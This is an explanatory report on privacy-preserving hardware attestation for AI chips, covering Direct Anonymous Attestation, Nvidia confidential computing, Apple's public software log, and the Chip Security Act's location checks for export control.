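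A chip computes *c* itself, without a live reply from Ben, by hashing *t* together with the message and the verifier's nonce. It can't choose a convenient *c*, because changing *t* changes the hash.

### The pseudonym and the name behind it

If the chip proved only this much, a verifier who received 10,000 attestations could not tell whether they came from 10,000 chips or from one busy chip. DAA therefore makes the chip show a pseudonym as well:

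*N* = ζ^*f* mod Γ

Γ is a fixed large prime. The verifier and chip compute ζ by hashing an agreed name, such as "export count, week 41". The zero-knowledge proof also covers *N*, so the chip can only use the *f* that the issuer signed.

As an example with small numbers, suppose that Γ is 23 and the name for the first week gives ζ = 2. A chip whose secret is 7 computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 23, and shows the remainder, 13. It shows 13 every time it attests that week, while a chip whose secret is 4 shows 16. In the second week a new name gives ζ = 3, and the same two chips show 2 and 12. To link the first chip's attestations across the two weeks, a verifier with both lists would need to work out that 13 and 2 came from the same secret.

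With numbers this small, someone could try every possible secret. Camenisch suggests a Γ of 1,632 bits and secrets of 208 bits, which makes that infeasible. Telling whether two pseudonyms under different names share the same secret *f* is then the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, and the scheme's anonymity depends on this problem being as hard as cryptographers believe.

Hashing a name to get ζ also helps prevent pseudonyms from being linked. In the example, 3 is the remainder of 2⁸, so anyone who knew that could raise the first week's pseudonym, 13, to the eighth power, get a remainder of 2, and link it to the second week's pseudonym. A verifier free to choose ζ could deliberately pick values related in this way. With a hash, nobody knows the exponent that relates one ζ to another, and the operator's computer can calculate ζ independently.

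The choice of name therefore determines the degree of privacy. A name that never changes gives every chip a permanent pseudonym, much like the Pentium III's serial number. If ζ is chosen at random for every attestation, attestations cannot be linked. If the name changes weekly, they can be linked only within the same week. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* describes this as the user's choice, but in an export scheme the government would probably set the name, and the operator would have to protect itself by refusing any name that had not changed on schedule.

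Smyth and colleagues found that if an issuer and a verifier used the same name, a chip gave the same pseudonym when joining as when attesting, so the two could work together to identify the chip. A company that did both jobs could easily reuse a name by accident. The researchers proposed putting a 0 in front of the name when joining and a 1 when attesting, before hashing it. They also recommended that a name state which verifier may use it, for what application and until what date, because two verifiers who share a name can pool their records.

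### Stolen keys and missing chips

If someone cuts open a chip, extracts its secret *f* and the issuer's signature on it, and publishes both, verifiers add *f* to a list. For each attestation, they compute ζ^*f* for every secret on the list and reject the attestation if its pseudonym *N* matches any of the results. Anyone can confirm that an entry is real by checking the issuer's signature, so the list needs no central authority. But publishing *f* lets anyone with old records compute that chip's past pseudonyms and pick out its attestations.

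A thief who keeps the stolen secret private is harder to catch. But if many copies of the secret are in use under one name, the verifier will see the same pseudonym suspiciously often, and it can limit each pseudonym to, for example, ten attestations a day.

These remedies don't help when a chip disappears with its secret intact, because the issuer never saw *f* and so can't put it on the list. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes this as the general difficulty of revocation in DAA, where even the manager of the group can't tell who signed. Using an extension that Camenisch describes, an issuer could put an expiry date in the credentials and refuse to renew those of chips reported stolen. However, a chip has to identify itself with its endorsement key to renew, so the issuer would end up with a list of the chips that hadn't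 renewed.

### Where anonymous attestation was used

TPMs with DAA were just reaching the market when Camenisch wrote in 2007. Intel later used a related scheme, *Enhanced Privacy ID* (EPID), in SGX, its technology for trusted execution environments. Intel gave each processor a unique signing key that belonged to a group, and ran an online service that checked the signatures. All of Intel's consumer processors with SGX supported EPID, so anonymous attestation reached ordinary PCs.

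Intel left EPID, its anonymous signature scheme, out of its newer server processors, mainly because data-centre customers preferred ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025, and SGX now supports only ordinary signatures.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to see anonymous attestation on AI chips, since data-centre companies would have to use it, but it isn't a fair test of the idea. A company that checks its own servers has no reason to hide them from itself, and may want to know which one failed. Its position would be different if a foreign government were checking them. The complaint about Intel's infrastructure also concerned the online service, and DAA doesn't need one.

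Work has continued on a smaller scale. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses names to limit how much data each anonymous participant can submit, and *Trollthrottle* (2020) adapts the pseudonyms for a system against astroturfing, the faking of grassroots opinion. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2021) is a draft of a way to fit DAA into the internet standards for attestation. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) notes that cryptographers are also designing versions to withstand quantum computers. They have reason to hurry, because a large enough quantum computer could extract *f* from a pseudonym, and anyone who had kept the old records could then link them all.

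### A constructed example: counting 10,000 chips

The following example is invented, and nobody has run such a scheme on AI chips. An export authority has licensed 10,000 chips to twenty foreign companies. Each chip has one DAA credential and must attest at least once a week under that week's name. In week 41, the verifier removes duplicates and counts 9,700 pseudonyms.

So 300 chips did not respond, and the verifier can't tell which ones. With serial numbers, it could identify them by checking the responses against a list. Nobody can list the expected pseudonyms, because that would require all 10,000 secrets. In week 42 the name changes, and so does every pseudonym. If the count is 9,700 again, the missing chips may be the same 300, a completely different 300, or a mixture.

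The count is still useful. If about 100 chips are normally off for repairs, the authority knows that some 200 need an explanation, without keeping a register of who runs which chip. The count is also hard to inflate. Copying one chip's secret into a hundred other devices would produce the same pseudonym a hundred times, and the verifier would count it once. But the issuer must enforce the limit of one credential per chip, because a TPM can derive a new *f* each time it joins, as Smyth and colleagues show. A chip with two credentials could be counted twice and so hide the absence of another.

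The count can't be used to identify a diverted chip, and diversion may not even lower it. A smuggled chip with an internet connection can attest from anywhere and be among the 9,700 that respond. A smuggler with a good laboratory could also extract the chip's secret before selling it, then keep attesting from a laptop. An honest company's spare chips in storage would be among the 300 that don't respond.

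The authority could narrow the search by having each credential reveal which company holds the chip. If a company had 500 credentials and only 260 responded, an inspector could visit and compare the serial numbers on the racks with the sales records to identify any missing chips. But the authority would also learn each week how much of every company's hardware was running, and a company with three chips would have almost no anonymity.

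A weekly certificate from an intermediary would give the same count with much simpler cryptography. The intermediary's records would also identify the missing 300, which an official chasing smugglers would probably consider an advantage. The main argument against DAA for export control is that it hides which machines are missing, which is what officials most need to know. DAA makes more sense as a compromise for buyers who would accept a count of their machines but would refuse or evade a register of them.

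Anonymity also makes the theft of the issuer's signing key more harmful. The thief could create credentials for chips that don't exist and use 300 of them to fill the gap. The verifier couldn't tell the false pseudonyms from the real ones, and would notice a problem only if the total went above 10,000. The issuer would then have to replace every credential.

### What the signature doesn't hide

DAA hides which chip signed a message but not where the message came from. Attestations arrive from network addresses, and a data centre's addresses usually identify the company and often the site. A verifier could sort the 9,700 attestations by address and watch each site from week to week without linking any pseudonyms. Timing could also help it recognise a machine that always reports at 17 seconds past nine on a Monday. The firmware hashes in an attestation can also reveal the site if only one site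 runs that version.

Operators could send their attestations at random times through a shared relay that removed the addresses. Whoever ran the relay would know which sites had reported but not which chips, so the relay would have a milder form of the intermediary's weakness.

The operator's own computer could also leak identifying information. TPMs are slow, so DAA leaves the steps that protect privacy to the computer that contains the TPM, and Camenisch notes that corrupt software there can attach an identifier to every message. The risk is small when the operator controls that software, but it may not be when a vendor or a government supplies the program that sends the attestations.

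A chip that secretly identified itself would be hard to detect. Its signatures contain numbers that should be random, but a manufacturer could replace some of them with an encrypted serial number, which would look random to anyone without the key. Schoen warned in 2003 that security hardware could leak secrets through attestation certificates in this way. Outsiders can check the published mathematics and the issuer's proof that it formed its public key correctly, but they can't check how a sealed chip generates its random numbers.

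An export authority may not want all these leaks closed, because a chip can't pass a location check without revealing where it is.

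## Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a feature called *confidential computing*, which can hide the work a GPU is doing even from the company that owns it. Unlike a TPM with anonymous attestation, which can prove that it is genuine without identifying itself, these GPUs do identify themselves. CNAS wanted chips that could provide evidence for claims about themselves without exposing the user's data, and these GPUs are probably the closest on the market.

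Nvidia sells confidential computing to businesses that handle sensitive data, and its *Confidential Computing for AI* mentions healthcare and finance in particular. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient records may have to rent GPUs, and the company that owns them can normally read whatever they process. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists what is unencrypted on an ordinary rented machine, including the prompts, the answers and the model's weights. Encrypting the records on disk and on the network doesn't solve this, because the computer has to decrypt them to process them.

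### Keeping the operator out

A tenant usually rents a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares a real one with other tenants' virtual machines. The operator runs them with software called a *hypervisor*, which can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which are trusted execution environments for virtual machines, prevent this. The processor makes a temporary key for each protected virtual machine, encrypts whatever that machine writes to memory, and decrypts it only inside the chip. The hypervisor can still copy the memory, but it gets encrypted data and never has the key.

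A GPU makes this harder because it can only compute on unencrypted data in its own memory, and the data arrives over a connection that the operator could tap. Nvidia has published only an outline of its solution. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by observing how an H100 communicates with its driver, the program through which a computer controls its GPU. The H100 belongs to the first generation of Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing. In this design, the driver runs inside the protected virtual machine.

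When the GPU starts, it agrees on a secret with the driver, and the two derive 44 keys from it for different channels and directions. A patient's record then travels like this:

1. The processor encrypts the record and puts the result in a shared area of memory, which the operator can read.
2. The GPU collects the encrypted copy, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
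3. The model works on the record there, while a firewall in the GPU stops the operator's software from reading the region.
4. The GPU encrypts the answer and returns it through the shared area.

Each side also counts its messages and uses the count in the encryption, so the operator can't record a message and send it again later.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area from outside. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value. Nvidia doesn't document most of these positions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 matter and asked Nvidia to explain them.

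The H100 has two larger gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it doesn't encrypt its memory chips or the direct links between GPUs. The paper says the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

### How the GPU proves what it is

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret called the *device identity key* into each GPU. As far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one small processor inside the chip can read it. When the GPU powers on, a security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and that firmware checks the next. The GPU then combines its secret with measurements of the firmware to produce an *attestation key*, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware would result in a different attestation key.

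A verifier follows a chain of five certificates to decide whether to believe a report. The device identity key signs the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key. The device identity certificate shows that this particular GPU came from Nvidia. A provisioner certificate, a model certificate and Nvidia's root certificate are above it in the chain. The driver supplies the upper part of the chain, but the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a dishonest driver could supply a false one.

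The report contains 64 records, most importantly hashes of the firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with Nvidia's golden values. If everything matches, the tenant knows that Nvidia made the GPU and approved its firmware, but not that the firmware is harmless. If Nvidia signed malicious firmware and published its hash as a golden value, every check would pass.

### A hospital's records, step by step

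Suppose the hospital rents one protected virtual machine with one GPU, and an AI developer supplies the model. The developer doesn't want the operator or the hospital to copy the weights, so it encrypts them and leaves the key with a *key broker*, a service that releases the key only after a successful attestation. Nvidia's reference design for this arrangement also prevents the developer from seeing the hospital's questions or the model's answers. The table describes this arrangement when everything works as intended.

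| Step | What the operator sees | What Nvidia sees | What the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine starts | The hospital's account, the hardware and the time | Nothing | Its own software |
| The hospital checks the GPU | A connection to Nvidia | The GPU's identity, its software versions and the sender's internet address | The full report and the result |
| The broker releases the key and the model loads | The size of the encrypted files | Nothing | That the model has loaded, but not its weights |
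| The model reads the records | Encrypted traffic, its timing and volume, and the power the GPU draws | Nothing | The records and the answers |
| The job ends | A GPU with its memory wiped, and the hours to bill | Whatever it kept from the check | The finished summaries |

The operator still learns a fair amount about the job. Ansari lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth among the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and maintenance. An operator could tell that the hospital had doubled its use of AI in a month, though not which patients it was treating. The operator could also switch the machine off, because confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a job will finish.

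Gu and colleagues found some less obvious leaks. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the labels around them readable, so an operator could follow their progress and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Larger transfers to that processor also took longer, so their timing could reveal their size. Neither leak exposes a patient's record. The researchers reported both leaks to Nvidia. They tested only one H100 and could not inspect part of Nvidia's software.

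The hospital could also leak the records itself, for instance by writing them to a log on an ordinary server. The example set-up in Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has no remote login, keeps prompts and answers out of the logs, and blocks most internet connections.

### What the attestation gives away

In Nvidia's current format, the result of a GPU check includes the GPU's model, a unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is switched on, but it has no field for patient records. It can also list the GPU's connections to the switches that join GPUs together. A tenant who has paid for eight linked GPUs may want to check those connections, and a regulator could use them to estimate the size of a cluster.

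The processor produces a separate attestation for the virtual machine, which includes a hash of the software the machine started with. That hash could reveal more, because it identifies any well-known program.

A GPU's unique identifier allows all of its attestations to be linked, and Nvidia keeps some of the information. In its product terms, Nvidia (2026) says it collects attestation data and telemetry from its attestation software, and may also collect internet addresses and certificates that identify a customer's GPU. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them, but sets no deadline. The terms also list the GPU's "device unique identity key pair" among the data. This is presumably careless wording, since a key pair would normally include the private key, which is never supposed to leave the chip.

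Nvidia also requires a paid licence for commercial use, and customers must keep records of that use for at least three years and let Nvidia audit them. Another clause bars cloud companies from stopping their customers from using the attestation services directly, so the hospital doesn't have to accept the operator's word that a GPU passed.

### Remote and local checking

The hospital can have Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) check the report, or check it on its own machine. With the remote service, the hospital sends the report to Nvidia, whose server compares the hashes and returns a signed pass or fail. Nvidia says this server also runs in a protected environment that can attest to its own software. The company clearly prefers the remote service, since its guide is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

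With local checking, the hospital's own software compares the hashes, but it still contacts Nvidia. The design in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* includes two of the company's cloud services, and the sample code has a web address for each. One service publishes the reference values for approved firmware and drivers, and the other reports whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate. Intel, which offers its own attestation service, says its local option for Nvidia GPUs replaces the request to the remote service but still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

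Local checking therefore keeps the full report off Nvidia's servers but may not hide much from the company. Gu and colleagues observed that the verifier requests the status of each certificate, one of which belongs to that GPU alone. The request for reference values depends on the driver and firmware versions. From these requests, Nvidia could work out which GPU somebody was checking, when, from what network address and with what software.

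A tenant can reduce this contact. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* indicates that the local tool can read reference values from a file, but the tenant would still need to know about revocations. For sites without an internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, software that keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. The copies can go out of date, so a site that last updated them a month ago might accept a GPU whose certificate Nvidia revoked last week.

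Under all these arrangements, Nvidia decides which firmware counts as good, so checking locally improves privacy more than it reduces the need to trust Nvidia. Revocation also gives the company a limited way to stop work. If it revoked the certificate of the hospital's GPU, the GPU would still run, but a key broker that followed the rules would refuse to release the model, and the hospital would know why.

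### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with protection on and off on a server with eight Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, protection slowed a large language model's output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. This is close to the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also published less favorable results. Protection caused a loss of 34 to 39% with standard software on one GPU, and 10 to 13% when training on all eight.

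With confidential computing on, the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, and the delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Sending the commands as one bundle removes most of that delay.

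The 34 to 39% loss occurred instead because protection forced the software to wait for each result to come back from the GPU before starting the next step. With a patch for this, the typical loss on one GPU was about 1%, though it was still 6.5% in a test with long inputs and outputs.

Training has a higher overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encryption reduces the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18%. The study covered a single server and did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers. The largest training runs, which regulators most want to know about, use thousands of GPUs across many servers, so the 10 to 13% figure may not apply to them.

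### A report from a sealed machine

An export authority that requested the same report as the hospital would learn that a particular GPU exists and runs approved firmware. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, also uses attestation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could let auditors test a model without direct access to its weights.

However, the authority can't see what the GPU is computing. A hospital summarising records and a developer training an undeclared model could return GPU reports that differ only in the identifier and the nonce. This is unavoidable if the protection works. A GPU that let the authority see its computation would need a way to give access to the authority and nobody else, which is the problem Clipper's designers had.

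The hash of the virtual machine's software helps the authority only a little. If the authority had approved a program in advance, it could confirm that a machine had started with that program. An unfamiliar hash would show only that the software was unfamiliar. Even an approved program might reveal little about the model being trained, since general-purpose training software can train any model.

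Confidential mode also shuts off some instruments a regulator might have used. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling tool stops tracing the GPU's work and that precise timers become unreliable. Nvidia did this deliberately, because such readings can leak protected data. Giving a government detailed activity readings would bring back some of that leakage. The government could instead rely on outside measurements of power and network traffic, or ask tenants to run an agreed measuring program inside the protected area, which is roughly what the proposals for proofs about workloads involve.

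### When the operator is the suspect

Researchers with physical access to the machines have undermined such attestations. Chip makers generally exclude these attacks from the protection they promise. Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for Nvidia's GPUs and the Intel and AMD processors that work with them. It covers an operator who taps the connection to the GPU or removes the card, but not sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip's package. Gu and colleagues consider those attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's terms are vaguer, requiring customers to agree that "no technology is absolutely secure".

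Researchers have found many software flaws in Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines, though firmware updates can often fix them. Any of these flaws could affect the GPU's security, because the virtual machine handles the data before the GPU does and has full control of the GPU.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model may be an acceptable risk for the hospital. A large cloud company has guards, is bound by contracts and has a reputation to protect, and it would gain little by attacking its own servers to read one hospital's files. The hospital mainly needs protection from curious employees and network intruders, and confidential computing is good at providing it.

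An export authority is in a much worse position, because the operator it suspects has physical access to the GPU. If a smuggler broke the GPU's protections, the false attestations would also mislead the smuggler's tenants, who would send private data to a machine that only appeared to protect it. A valid attestation is good evidence when the operator has no reason to cheat, but otherwise the authority would also have to inspect the hardware.

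### Apple's public log

The hospital has to trust Nvidia's golden values, and it sees only the ones it asks for. If a government compelled Nvidia to sign doctored firmware for this one hospital, Nvidia could give the hospital a matching golden value and everyone else the normal ones. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a defence against such targeting.

Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* says that Private Cloud Compute began in 2024 on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. Apple has since extended it to Google Cloud, where it uses Nvidia's confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX on the processors, and Google's Titan chip as the root of trust, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). In Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google's cloud*,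 Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, says the core requirements haven't changed. These include keeping no data after a request ends, giving administrators no special access to a running server, and "verifiable transparency".

To meet the last requirement, Apple publishes the software that its servers run and records each version's hash in a public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it gets an attestation from the server and checks that the server's software is in the log. If it isn't, the phone doesn't send anything. Converge Digest (2026) reports that Apple kept control of the software attestation when it moved onto Google's machines.

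Public logs usually store their entries in a *Merkle tree*. A computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash called the *root*. If *H* is the hash function and *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of four entries, then

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, Apple needs to send only *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The phone already has *h*₃ from the attestation, so it can calculate the root and compare it with the one Apple has signed. A proof for a log with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, needs only twenty hashes. Changing, deleting or adding an entry changes the root, but if entries have only been added, Apple can prove with a similarly short proof that the new log still contains everything in the old one. A researcher who saved last month's root can therefore catch Apple rewriting the log.

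This makes it hard for Apple to secretly give one person different software. The person's phone would refuse to use the special version unless Apple put it in the log, where researchers could find it. Apple could try showing that person a separate copy of the log, but the two copies would have different roots, and anyone who compared them would notice. A government could still order Apple to change the software for everyone, but the new version would be public.

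The log can't show that the software is safe. A deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary bug, and somebody still has to find it, which took years in Juniper's case. The log also records only software, so it can't reveal a planted circuit or the use of a stolen attestation key to make a server appear to run listed software when it doesn't. On Google's machines, users depend on Nvidia, Intel and Google, as well as Apple, to prevent such attacks.

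With a similar log for GPU firmware, a foreign buyer could check that its GPUs run the same firmware as everyone else's, and could see when an update changed a location check or added a new control. Researchers would also need to be able to read the firmware, because a hash alone would show that something had changed but not what. The GPU would also have to refuse unlisted firmware, as the iPhone refuses unlisted servers. Otherwise, the operator would learn of a secret update only after it was running.

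## The Chip Security Act and location checks

The United States is close to giving its export authority a job similar to that of the imaginary authority that counted 10,000 chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Department of Commerce, which licenses American exports, require some way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. One permitted method is the timed location check, which the Act calls *ping-based location verification*.

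### The smuggling cases

Supporters of the Act argue mostly from criminal cases. In March 2026 the Department of Justice accused three people, two American and one Chinese, of conspiring to ship 600 export-controlled Nvidia chips to China. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial, puts their value at $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of an eight-GPU server than of a single chip, so the 600 may be servers. In another case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

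Such cases involve only people who got caught, so they don't show how many chips have reached China in total. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* that there were credible reports of smuggling, some of them not public.

Chinese companies can also use chips without smuggling them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where their licences allow. Commerce is dealing with rentals separately, and in November 2026 it said it would restrict shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries in the region.

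### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Act on 8 May 2025 (Cotton's office, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced a House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Four Republicans and four Democrats, including Foster, sponsored the House version.

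By July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had softened the bill by doubling the main deadline to a year, listing methods other than electronic tracking, and adding a clause about kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by a Senate supporter, reported that senators planned to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

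The reporter Maggie Eastland found that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. He was the last person who needed to agree. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so this one is likely to pass. The Act could still be removed first. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a different chip bill removed from that year's defence bill.

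Eastland's sources said that the Act had changed little in the negotiations. If so, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June, is a good guide to the final wording.

### What the June wording requires

The amendment covers chips that companies design or market for data centres. It does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement inside the United States. Commerce would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to put them into force. It could choose among these methods:

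- periodic inspections or inventories at the site that the licence names
- periodic declarations that every chip is accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable
- pings from a "trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware
- anything else that Commerce decides can show, with "significant confidence", that nobody has diverted the chip

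Commerce could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. A cloud company in Norway might only have to sign a declaration, while one in a country that smugglers often use might have to answer pings.

The table compares this wording with the original House bill.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| What a mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
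| Reports to Commerce | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering |
| Record of chips | Commerce may record each chip's location and end-user, with information from licence holders | The same record, with information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips |
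| Later mechanisms | Commerce must study workload checks and ways to alter illicitly acquired chips, and must require any mechanism it finds appropriate | No mention of either study, and Commerce may require improvements |
| Disabling chips | No clause | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Confidentiality | A priority for later mechanisms | Reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risk is a priority for later mechanisms |

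The second row probably matters most for privacy. The original bill required a mechanism to establish where a chip was. Now the mechanism only has to establish that the chip isn't in a forbidden country, meaning one that is under a US arms embargo or that Commerce adds to the list. This can take much less information than locating the chip.

The June wording broadens the reporting duty but no longer requires Commerce to impose it. Under the 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report any bad news it received. Under the June wording, a chip that stopped responding could also trigger a report, after a reasonable time for repairs. The March committee text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, but the June wording changed this to "may include".

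The clause on kill switches is weaker than it may appear. It says only that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require one, and it doesn't forbid Commerce from doing so. Another clause preserves all of Commerce's other powers over exports, so a future Secretary of Commerce who wanted a kill switch could look for authority in another law. The kill switch clause also rules out any reading that directs Commerce to "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully" was not in the July 2025 draft, and its only effect seems to be to leave room for requirements that weaken cybersecurity slightly.

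The privacy clause covers only later improvements, not the first pings or the record of chips. For those two, Commerce must consult privacy experts and explain how the rules would work in countries with their own data laws. The amendment also applies a section of the 2018 export-control law that generally shields companies' information from public release. But the amendment doesn't limit how long Commerce may keep the record or which other agencies may see it.

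The record could list the "current end-user" of every exported chip. The amendment doesn't define the term, but in export law it normally means the company that receives and uses the goods. Here that would presumably be the operator, not a tenant or a person typing a question. If Commerce interpreted the term to include tenants, the record would show which companies were building AI on which machines.

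Rehman, who has no legal training and supports a pause in AI development, thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty. It probably could, but this means people are already proposing a second use for a record that doesn't exist yet.

### How a ping limits distance

A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so a ping has to go through the computer that contains it.

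1. The landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends a fresh nonce and starts a clock.
2. The host computer passes the nonce to the GPU, which signs it with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

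Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. In 10 milliseconds (ms) a signal covers 2,000 km. It has to go out and back in that time, so the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away. In general,

*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round trip in seconds and *d* is the distance in kilometres. Each millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

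The actual distance is almost always shorter than the limit the server calculates. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server. The cable follows roads and railways, so it is 450 km long and the signal takes 4.5 ms to go both ways. Routers add half a millisecond, and the chip takes 2 ms to sign. The server measures 7 ms and calculates that the chip is within 700 km, which is true but not very precise. The server's operator could subtract the signing time, but only if they were certain that the chip couldn't sign any faster.

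An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip can't sign a nonce before receiving it. Putting a relay next to the server doesn't help. The relay doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward the nonce to the chip and wait for the signed reply, and the signal still travels the full distance.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 ms. A cautious verifier would therefore use this higher speed to calculate distance limits, which makes each limit 50% longer.

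### Using several servers

One server places the chip within a circle, and a second can narrow the area considerably. Suppose servers A and B are 1,500 km apart on an east-west line. The chip answers A in 10 ms and B in 8 ms, so it is within 1,000 km of A and 800 km of B. It must therefore be in the lens-shaped area where the two circles overlap. The lens is 1,000 + 800 − 1,500 = 300 km wide from east to west and nearly 1,000 km long from north to south. A third server to the north or south could cut off much of that length.

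The verifier has to treat each response time as an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Some methods of locating computers treat delay as an estimate of distance, and these are easy to fool. An operator could add 5 ms to its replies to one server and 2 ms to another to shift the estimated position to a different city. With upper limits, added delay enlarges the circles and the area where they overlap, but that area always includes the chip's real position.

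For the Act's purposes, the verifier may not need to know which city a chip is in. Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If a GPU answers a server in Singapore in under 10 ms, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even if microwave towers relayed the signal.

### Borders and missing replies

Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. To show that a GPU there is not in China, the verifier has to keep the total unexplained delay in the round trip, including signing, routers and bends in the cable, below about 1.5 ms. Adding servers doesn't raise this limit, because no server can be 150 km closer to the chip than to the border. The GPU in the earlier example takes 2 ms for signing alone, so it would fail the check even if it had never been moved.

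A ping can show that a chip is near a server but can't show that it is far away, so a failed check proves little. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Hanoi with a slow router. The June wording on reports, about checks that "fail to confirm", is therefore technically accurate, but honest operators near a border could generate many of the reports.

Chips that are offline can't respond to location checks. Some customers with highly sensitive work deliberately keep their machines off the internet, and a smuggler would do the same to avoid detection. A verifier can't tell the two apart from the lack of a response. An operator could install a landmark server inside its own building, but then somebody would have to make sure that the server stayed there. For an offline site, sending an inspector may be simpler.

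A smuggler could also defeat a ping by stealing the chip's private key, but would need a good laboratory and would have to extract the key from every chip. The criminal cases involve tools as simple as hair dryers, so a check that a laboratory could defeat might still stop a lot of smuggling.

### What the server learns

A ping doesn't reveal prompts, model weights or the type of work a GPU is doing. The server learns:

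- which chip answered, from its certificate
- when it answered
- the network address that the reply came from
- the area in which the chip must be

If the chip sends a full attestation report instead of signing only the nonce, the server also learns its firmware version.

A year of replies could be commercially valuable, even though a single reply is of little interest. Whoever ran the server could see when 5,000 new GPUs came online at one site, how often machines broke down, and whether an operator was moving its hardware to another country. Competitors and investors would pay for this information, and a foreign intelligence service would probably try to steal it.

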